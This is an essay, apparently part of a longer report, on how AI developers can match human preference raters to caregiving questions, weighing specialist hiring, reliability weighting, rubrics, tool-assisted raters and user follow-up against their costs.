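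The newer *HealthBench Professional* is further from home care. Its conversations are about work that clinicians bring to ChatGPT, such as consultations, paperwork and medical research. Physicians wrote the conversations, and three or more physicians settled the scoring criteria for each. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (September 2026) announced a test built with more than 80 licensed mental health experts. OpenAI says the situations in which people turn to AI include supporting someone they care about, which many people without a licence have done for years.

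GDPval tests models on paid work, and its selection rules leave out family carers at two points. According to OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025), the company began with the nine industries that each contribute over 5 percent of American GDP. Within each industry, it selected the five occupations that pay the most in total wages and consist mainly of knowledge work, meaning that at least 60 percent of their tasks involve no physical labour.

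*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2026) covers 44 occupations, including registered nurses, social workers, concierges and private detectives, but not home care aides or childcare workers. Low pay alone might not have excluded home care aides, because America has so many of them, but washing, lifting and dressing people is physical work. A daughter who bathes her father is also excluded because GDP doesn't count unpaid work at home.

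These rules make sense for a test of economically valuable office work. OpenAI acknowledges that the first version is limited, and *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) lists manual work and tasks that need extensive tacit knowledge among its exclusions. Tacit knowledge is what people know how to do but find hard to put into words, such as telling from a man's face that this is a bad moment to mention the bath. GDPval does include caring in the form of nursing care plans, which are documents that professionals write.

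The experts who took part in GDPval also worked in very different conditions from the people in the union's survey.

| | Data workers in the union's survey | GDPval experts |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | Median of $15 an hour | "Well compensated", with no figure given |
| Getting the work | Often a qualifying test, unpaid for 53% | At least four years in the occupation, an interview, a background check, training and a quiz |
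| Time for one judgement | About five minutes in several accounts | Over an hour on average |

GDPval graders needed more time partly because they had more to examine. A grader might have to compare a set of spreadsheets that took a professional a day to make with an AI model's version, whereas most chatbot answers fit on a screen. Even with an hour and an average of 14 years' experience, the experts agreed only 71 percent of the time. GDPval is still a clear example of a company matching judges to subjects, since people from the relevant occupation graded each piece of work.

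OpenAI has also built a test of unpaid work, *LifeVal*, which was released in November 2026. It measures how well AI helps with everyday tasks such as finding childcare and dealing with government paperwork. 杨 (2026) explains in *OpenAI 发布 LifeVal 基准*, an article on the Chinese technology site DoNews, that OpenAI began with surveys of how people spend their time, which count an hour of unpaid care like any other hour. It then asked a representative sample of 3,995 people what they would most like an AI assistant to help with. The tasks include buying food within a budget and planning meals and care for a relative with diabetes.

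OpenAI therefore measures unpaid tasks as well as paid work. It has used LifeVal for the past year to improve its models, so unpaid tasks already influence their development. But asking people what they want help with doesn't reveal what experienced people consider good help. A survey can establish that families want meal plans for a diabetic parent, but whether the top-rated plan works for a parent who hides biscuits depends on what the people who wrote the scoring criteria knew.

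### What raters know from home

Some general raters have probably done some of the tasks they judge, although this discussion has so far assumed that they have never bathed a parent or fed a family on very little. One worker in the union's report, an internet safety evaluator in Pennsylvania, works while her daughter plays and naps because she can't afford childcare. She buys meat on sale, divides it into portions and freezes it. You couldn't tell this from her job title, but she might well judge the $75 meal plan better than a dietitian, and could be the first to notice that sesame oil has to be bought by the bottle.

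A quarter of the workers surveyed relied on public assistance, mostly food aid and Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. Some of them must have learned about tight food budgets and government forms from experience. About a third of those surveyed had a disability. In interviews, workers said the job suits people whose health or care responsibilities keep them from ordinary employment. If so, people who rate from home may be more likely than the general public to look after someone.

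AWU-CWA and TechEquity don't report how many respondents were parents or carers, so their interviews can show that such raters exist but not how common they are. Developers don't appear to publish this either, and it is unclear whether they or their vendors ask. Mercor told Cox that it hires experts "for their expertise and judgement", which shows how the company wants clients and the public to see its workforce but not what those experts do at home. For example, a recruiter will have checked the law degree of a lawyer who earns $150 an hour judging contracts, but that lawyer may also spend her evenings with a mother who has dementia.

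Asking raters whether they have cared for someone would be easy, but their answers might not be reliable. Workers who fear losing tasks have a reason to hide that a parent may need them at short notice. If questions about caring paid extra, others would have a reason to claim experience they don't have. "Carer" is also a broad category. Looking after a toddler teaches a person a good deal about bathing someone who resists, but much less about caring for a man who remembers running his own household.

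The data may also fail to reflect what carers know even when some of the raters are carers. Suppose one rater in five has cared for someone with dementia, and 70 percent of these carers prefer the washcloth to the schedule, compared with 30 percent of everyone else. The washcloth then gets 38 percent of the votes, and the reward model learns to score the schedule higher. Carers would have to make up half the pool to produce a tie. If the developer takes the majority vote of five randomly chosen raters, about two-thirds of these panels will include at least one carer, but only 6 percent will have a majority of carers.

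## Ways to match raters to tasks, and how they have fared

Carers scattered through a large pool of raters will usually be outvoted. A developer can prevent this by choosing who rates which comparisons, or can keep the same raters and give them some of what carers know. Researchers have tried versions of both, mostly in subjects such as law and programming, where qualifications are easy to check.

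### Hiring people who know the subject

The obvious method is to sort requests by subject and recruit suitable raters for each. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) did this for NVIDIA in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, a collection of 40,476 comparisons. Raters needed a degree in a relevant subject to judge answers about science and mathematics, experience as software engineers to judge code, and fluency to judge answers in other languages. The other 46 percent of the collection was general requests, which would probably have included a question about bathing a parent, and raters needed no such qualification to judge those.

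Reward models trained on this data scored about 10 percentage points higher than earlier ones on two standard tests. But the dataset was also more than four times the size of its predecessor and had much longer conversations, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from using specialists.

The specialists agreed with each other about as much as the general raters did, with kappas of roughly 0.9 for science, code and general requests. But the researchers calculated these figures after filtering the votes. Three to five people judged each comparison, and they kept only the three votes that agreed most closely. If even those three were far apart, they discarded the comparison.

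A filter like this could undo the benefit of recruiting experienced people. If four general raters clearly prefer the nine o'clock schedule and one woman who has bathed her father clearly prefers the washcloth, the filter removes her vote as an outlier. The data then contains three votes for the schedule and no record of her disagreement.

A developer can also test what people know instead of relying on certificates, so that someone without a certificate can qualify. *Cross-domain-aware Worker Selection with Training for Crowdsourced Annotation* (2024) describes a procedure in which candidates work through practice tasks in the target subject, and the developer chooses the best performers for the real work based on their accuracy and their record in other subjects. For dementia care, the practice tasks could be comparisons in which one answer has a known fault.

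Whoever writes the answer key could favour their own profession's conventions. Limiting the test to faults that both clinicians and carers recognise would help prevent this. Testing general ability would be a poor substitute. According to Coyne, Anthropic researchers in 2022 chose raters mainly for how sophisticated and varied their conversations with the model were. This method finds articulate people, who may not be carers.

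Experience without a certificate is harder to check. Suppose one applicant in ten has cared for someone with dementia, and a fifth of the others falsely say they have, because the work pays more. Only 36 percent of those who claim this experience would have it. Screening that rejected four in five false claims and one in ten true ones would raise the share to 71 percent among those accepted.

Written questions about caring would be a weak screen, because applicants could ask a chatbot for the answers. A developer could instead ask about caring in a long questionnaire about many kinds of experience, before anyone knows which kind pays extra, and ask again some months later. An experienced carer might catch more false claims in a ten-minute conversation, but probably not all of them, since Collins managed to pass for a physicist.

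### Learning from the votes whom to ask

Raters' past votes may also reveal who is reliable on which subject. Daniels-Koch and Freedman showed in simulation that choosing the most expert rater can improve training, but they gave the algorithm each rater's true reliability. Liu, Shi and Sun (2024), in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, estimate it from data and then choose the pair of answers and the rater together. Their procedure has four steps:

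1. Sort past requests by subject and raters into groups. Find the reliabilities (one β for each group on each subject) and the reward model settings that together make the recorded votes most probable.
2. For every pair of answers still waiting and every available rater, calculate how much that rater's vote would teach the reward model.
3. Send the most informative pair to the rater whose vote on it would be worth most.
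4. Add the vote to the data, update the reward model, and return to step 2 until the money runs out.

For a single pair, the calculation in step 2 comes down to a short formula:

information = β² × p × (1 − p)

Here p is the chance that the rater picks answer A, according to the current scores. If A leads by 1 point, a vote from a rater with a β of 2 is worth 0.42 and a vote from a rater with a β of 0.5 is worth 0.06, so the more reliable rater is about seven times as informative. If A leads by 6 points, the votes are worth 0.00002 and 0.011, so the less reliable rater is more useful to ask, as Barnett and colleagues also found. The full algorithm makes this calculation for thousands of features of the text at once and favours votes that improve the estimates for all of them.

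The researchers tried the method on PRISM, a collection of people's scores for chatbot replies, with 14 groups of raters and 22 topics. They trained reward models on up to 5,000 comparisons and had each model pick the best of the two to four replies to each question. The chosen replies had an average human score of 69.7 out of 100, compared with 68.7 when pairs and raters were picked at random. With larger batches, the scores were 69.8 for the method and 69.3 for random picks.

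These gains are small, and the benefit of choosing the rater is less certain than that of the whole method. When the algorithm chose the rater but took pairs at random, the score rose by 0.6 points with the smaller batches and fell by 0.2 with the larger ones. To make the estimates possible, the researchers assumed that all the groups are equally reliable on one topic and set every group's β to 1 there. The trial used existing ratings, so it doesn't show what would happen if a developer sent live questions to chosen raters.

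Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, leave the choice of raters alone and decide how much to trust each one during training. They give every rater a weight, w, between 0 and 1:

P(rater gives label y) = w × P(model gives label y) + (1 − w) / K

K is the number of possible labels. A rater with a w of 0 is guessing, and the model learns nothing from her labels. Training adjusts the weights and the model together to make the recorded labels as probable as possible, without anyone supplying the right answers.

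This method raised a model's accuracy from 84.7 to 92.4 percent on real labels for whether Wikipedia comments were personal attacks, with one label per comment. The researchers had built the pool from the 150 most accurate and 150 least accurate workers, so accuracy varied more within it than it would in most pools. On a collection whose raters had all been trained to a similar standard, the method made almost no difference.

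*REALM* sorts items into categories and does not handle preference comparisons directly. It also estimates reliability least well with only two options, such as a choice between A and B. In one such simulation, it gave a weight of only 0.28 to a rater who was right 90 percent of the time, although it still ranked the raters correctly.

In the same simulation, which used questions about everyday physical tasks, two other raters were wrong 90 percent of the time. The largest model reached 26 percent accuracy with ordinary training and 76 percent with *REALM*. The votes alone could not have shown that the majority was wrong. Most likely, the model's earlier training had taught it something about physical tasks, so it assigned a higher probability to the accurate rater's labels. A model that started with the general raters' misconception about dementia might instead learn to give the carers'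 labels less weight.

Early mistakes can also persist. *A Survey on Cost Types, Interaction Schemes, and Annotator Performance Models* (2021) points out that a system trained on partly false labels will misestimate its raters' accuracy and then use those estimates to choose whom to ask next. Some methods therefore try out many raters before favouring any. This helps with chance errors in the early votes, but it would not correct a misconception that most raters share. To correct that, the developer needs some comparisons whose answers are known from another source.

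### Writing the experience down

A few experienced people could write a rubric for many others, or an LLM judge, to apply. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on language models, recommends having experts try a draft guideline on varied and difficult cases, then discuss their disagreements and revise the guideline. A neutral expert settles any deadlock, so that the person who argues longest doesn't automatically win. The experts' labels then supply criteria for an LLM judge and a standard for checking it.

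For the shower request, raters using such a rubric might check whether the answer mentions a medical cause for a sudden refusal, covers the risk of falling, and suggests a plan one tired person could keep up. A general rater could judge each point without ever having bathed another person.

A rubric can still miss what makes one answer better than another. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 51 practising lawyers assess AI answers to 30 legal tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 had written answers to each task at three levels of quality, which the researchers set by varying its instructions. The lawyers alternated between scoring answers against a rubric written by legal experts and choosing the better of two answers.

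| | Rubric scores | Pairwise choices |
|---|---|---|
| Favoured the answer meant to be better | 54.2% | 66.9% |
| Correlation with the intended order, after pooling the lawyers' judgements | 0.15 | 0.91 |
| Median time per judgement | 4.7 minutes | 1.9 minutes |

The lawyers did much better with less time when they simply compared answers. Answers of different quality earned the same points on about three-quarters of the rubric criteria.

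But the better answers were usually longer. The researchers had lawyers judge 300 pairs with the lengths reversed, and estimated that about 66 percent of the pairwise method's advantage over chance was associated with length. Without that share, the lawyers would have favoured the better answer only about 56 percent of the time. Some of the extra length may have been useful detail, so the preference for longer answers may not be purely a bias, and longer answers may have scored better on the rubrics too. Still, the result is weaker evidence against rubrics than it first appears.

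The trial also gave the rubrics to lawyers, who could judge the answers without them. A rubric might help a general rater more, because she has less knowledge of her own to rely on.

How well an LLM applies an expert's instructions seems to vary with the task. Tseng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators*, gave models the guidelines that experts had used to label texts in finance, law and biomedicine. The models matched the experts' labels 63 to 69 percent of the time on average, but they did so more than 80 percent of the time on one legal task and less than 50 percent on another. Current models would probably do better.

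Putting expertise into words remains difficult even with newer models. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) compared ways of making a model judge proposals as each of nine experts would. Giving the model the expert's explicit criteria and reasoning did not consistently help. Matching the experts was easier on qualities visible in the proposal than on those that required outside knowledge or a value judgement.

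A rubric therefore seems most useful for faults that someone can name in advance, such as two dishes that need the oven at different temperatures. Raters could check each answer against the rubric before comparing answers as usual, and could still prefer one for reasons the rubric leaves out. Experienced people could then review a sample of the results and add whatever the rubric had missed.

### Giving general raters tools and reference material

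A rater who doesn't know whether a washcloth is enough to keep skin healthy could look it up. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) measured how much such help improves reward models. Raters worked in three ways, on sets of comparisons that the researchers had confirmed were similar in quality. The starting reward model averaged 71.0 on standard tests.

| What the raters had | Reward model's score afterwards |
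|---|---|
| The conversation and two answers | 71.4 |
| Also a description of the task and guidance on what a good answer needs | 72.1 |
| Also search engines, AI assistants and rules for using them | 74.2 |

The sets differed by up to 0.6 points, so the data could easily account for the first gain, but the gain with tools is too large to explain that way. The rules required raters to use a search engine for factual claims and to have an AI run any code, but the raters remained responsible for the final choice.

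The researchers also compared labels from different methods with their own carefully checked labels. On objective questions, people without AI tools agreed with the checked labels 81 percent of the time, LLMs alone 75 percent, and LLMs guided by human labels 87 percent. Adding similar examples that people had already labelled raised the guided LLMs' agreement to 93 percent. On subjective questions, people without AI tools agreed 76 percent of the time and the guided LLMs 77 percent, or 84 percent with the added examples.

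These agreement figures are biased towards the methods that used AI, because the people who made the checked labels could use AI assistants too. The reward model scores are better evidence that tools help. We can't conclude much about caregiving from either result, since most of the data concerned information and programming. The raters also prioritised objective questions and discarded pairs when they couldn't tell which answer was better, so they might well have discarded a pair of sensible plans for a reluctant father.

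The main danger is that raters who consult the same AI will copy the same mistake. Wang and colleagues encouraged their raters to search the web but banned LLM tools. A developer could also provide a short reference sheet, written by clinicians and carers, and ask raters to mark which fact changed their choice. The developer could then trace a bad fact and correct the votes that depended on it.

### Having raters try the task

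Some tasks are cheap to try. Before rating meal plans, a rater could shop for one and cook it for five evenings. Five hours of cooking at $15 an hour would cost $75, and food perhaps another $75. That $150 adds 30 cents to each comparison if the rater does 500, but $7.50 if the rater does 20, so this makes sense only if the rater keeps getting questions about meals.

The drawing experiment gives some reason to expect this would change a rater's judgements, but not that it would make them more accurate. In five evenings, a rater would also learn only about the first week of a meal plan, while the user may have to live on that budget for years. A rater who cooks well might find the plan easy and assume the user would too.

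Raters can often test part of an answer at their desks. For instance, they could put the ingredients of the $75 plan into a supermarket's online basket, or check that a helpline serves the user's country. These checks take a few minutes and apply to the answer being rated, whereas a week of cooking gives a rater experience of only one plan.

A rater can't usefully try looking after a parent with dementia for a week. If she let a colleague wash her arms and face while she sat in a chair, she might learn something about being cold and hurried, but she would understand what was happening and could stop it at any time. For this kind of task, it would be better to find raters who have done it.

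### Asking the person who used the advice

Unlike the raters, the daughter in the shower example will eventually know how the advice worked in her bathroom. With her consent, a developer could ask her two weeks later what she tried, what happened and whether she would do it again. Asking her immediately would mostly measure how the answer sounded to her.

She will usually have tried only one answer, so comparing two would take a randomised trial with many families, like the one suggested earlier for testing advice. If washing became easier for 60 percent of families with one answer and 50 percent with the other, the trial would need about 390 reports on each answer to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. If only one family in five replied, the developer would need to contact about 3,900 families in total.

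The families who reply may not be typical. Suppose one answer works for 60 percent of families and another for 50 percent, and that three in ten families reply when the advice works but only one in ten when it fails. The success rates among the replies would then be 82 and 75 percent. The better answer would still come out ahead, but both rates would be far too high. If one answer also exhausted people so much that they stopped replying, even the order could be wrong. A single question with a one-tap option for "we gave up" might reach some of these families.

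The daughter's report also leaves out her father's experience. She may like a schedule that frightens him, and he may be unable to say so. Asking her how he behaved during and after the wash would give better evidence than asking only whether she was satisfied. This method is slow and demanding, so it suits common questions on which raters disagree or whose answers they can't check.

### What a matched rater is worth

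If raters' errors are random, then by the earlier vote arithmetic, one rater who is right 80 percent of the time is as accurate as a majority vote of eleven raters who are each right 62 percent of the time. A developer could therefore justify paying the matched rater up to eleven times as much per vote as a general rater.

At $15 an hour and five minutes per comparison, one general rater's vote costs $1.25 and eleven votes cost $13.75. A matched rater who takes the same time could earn up to $165 an hour before the eleven votes became cheaper. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a test of reward models, offered subject experts $250 an hour. By this calculation, that is too much for a rater who is right 80 percent of the time, but reasonable for one who is right 88 percent of the time, because she replaces about twenty-one general raters.

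The elevenfold figure assumes that the developer keeps only the majority verdict on each pair. A reward model can also use the margin, since a ten-to-one vote suggests a larger gap between the answers than a six-to-five vote. By the information formula above, when the answers are 1 point apart, the matched rater's vote is worth only about five general votes, which lowers her break-even pay to just under $80 an hour.

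This calculation no longer applies if the errors are systematic. Suppose a shared misconception makes each general rater right only 40 percent of the time. A majority of eleven is then right 25 percent of the time, and a majority of 101 about 2 percent of the time. The developer would spend $126 on the larger panel and almost certainly get the wrong answer. Adding general raters cannot replace the matched rater in this case, whatever she charges.

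Most collections will contain both kinds of comparison. In the invented care questions from the discussion of agreement, general raters did as well as carers on four-fifths of the pairs and much worse on the rest. Suppose a general vote costs $1, a carer's costs $5, and the developer has 10,000 such pairs.

| Who rates the pairs | Cost | Right overall |
|---|---|---|
| General raters rate all of them | $10,000 | 78% |
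| Carers rate a random fifth | $18,000 | 80% |
| Carers rate the hard fifth | $18,000 | 90% |
| Carers rate all of them | $50,000 | 90% |

Finding the hard fifth of pairs matters more than hiring many carers. Disagreement among general raters won't identify those pairs, because in this example the raters mostly agree on them. A developer could have both general raters and carers rate 200 pairs on each subject, for $1,200 a subject, and then send carers the subjects on which the two groups differ. Real subjects would not divide so neatly, so the saving would be smaller.

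### Costs that don't appear in the budget

Rating can be hard on the people whose knowledge is most useful. A woman who spends her evenings calming her mother may not want to spend her free hour reading about similar situations. Sending carers only the hard pairs reduces their work, and letting them skip a case without losing pay makes it easier to stop. Former carers could do some of the rating, although they may be harsher judges. Writing and revising a rubric also takes fewer people than rating thousands of answers.

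A small pool of raters can replace one shared bias with another. Fifty carers from the same forum may have similar incomes, family arrangements and ideas about duty. If their votes on a pair of answers have a correlation of 0.1, the fifty votes carry about as much information as eight or nine independent ones. It would help to recruit through several organisations and to include paid care workers and people who cared for a relative but never joined a group.

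Experienced raters may also prefer different answers than the chatbot's users do, as the experiments with fiction and medical answers suggest. If experts alone judge the answers, the data will reflect their taste as well as their knowledge. A developer can limit this by asking experts only whether the advice is correct and workable, and asking likely users whether it is clear and bearable to read.

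### Which method suits which question

The choice depends on whether the developer needs the rating to apply the designers' own standard, provide evidence, or make a decision with some public authority, in Coyne's terms.

| What the developer wants to know | Most suitable method |
|---|---|
| Is a factual claim correct? | General raters with search tools, and specialists where a mistake could be dangerous |
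| Does the answer contain a fault that someone can name in advance? | A rubric written by experienced people, applied by general raters or an LLM judge |
| Will a meal plan or household routine work? | Desk checks first, then a short trial by raters who will judge many similar answers |
| Can a family carer keep this up? | Current and former carers, with follow-up reports from users |
| Which rater is more careless or inconsistent? | Reliability estimates from past votes, with some known answers |
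| Is the tone clear and kind? | People like those who will read the answer |
| How far should a chatbot help to press an unwilling person? | A representative panel that has heard from carers and people with dementia |

The shower request belongs in several of these rows. A clinician could write the check for a sudden medical cause, and a general rater could apply it. Carers could judge whether the daughter would still be following the schedule on the fourth day, and the daughter could report after two weeks whether she was still following it. The panel would decide how often her father should be able to refuse, because none of the others could settle that.
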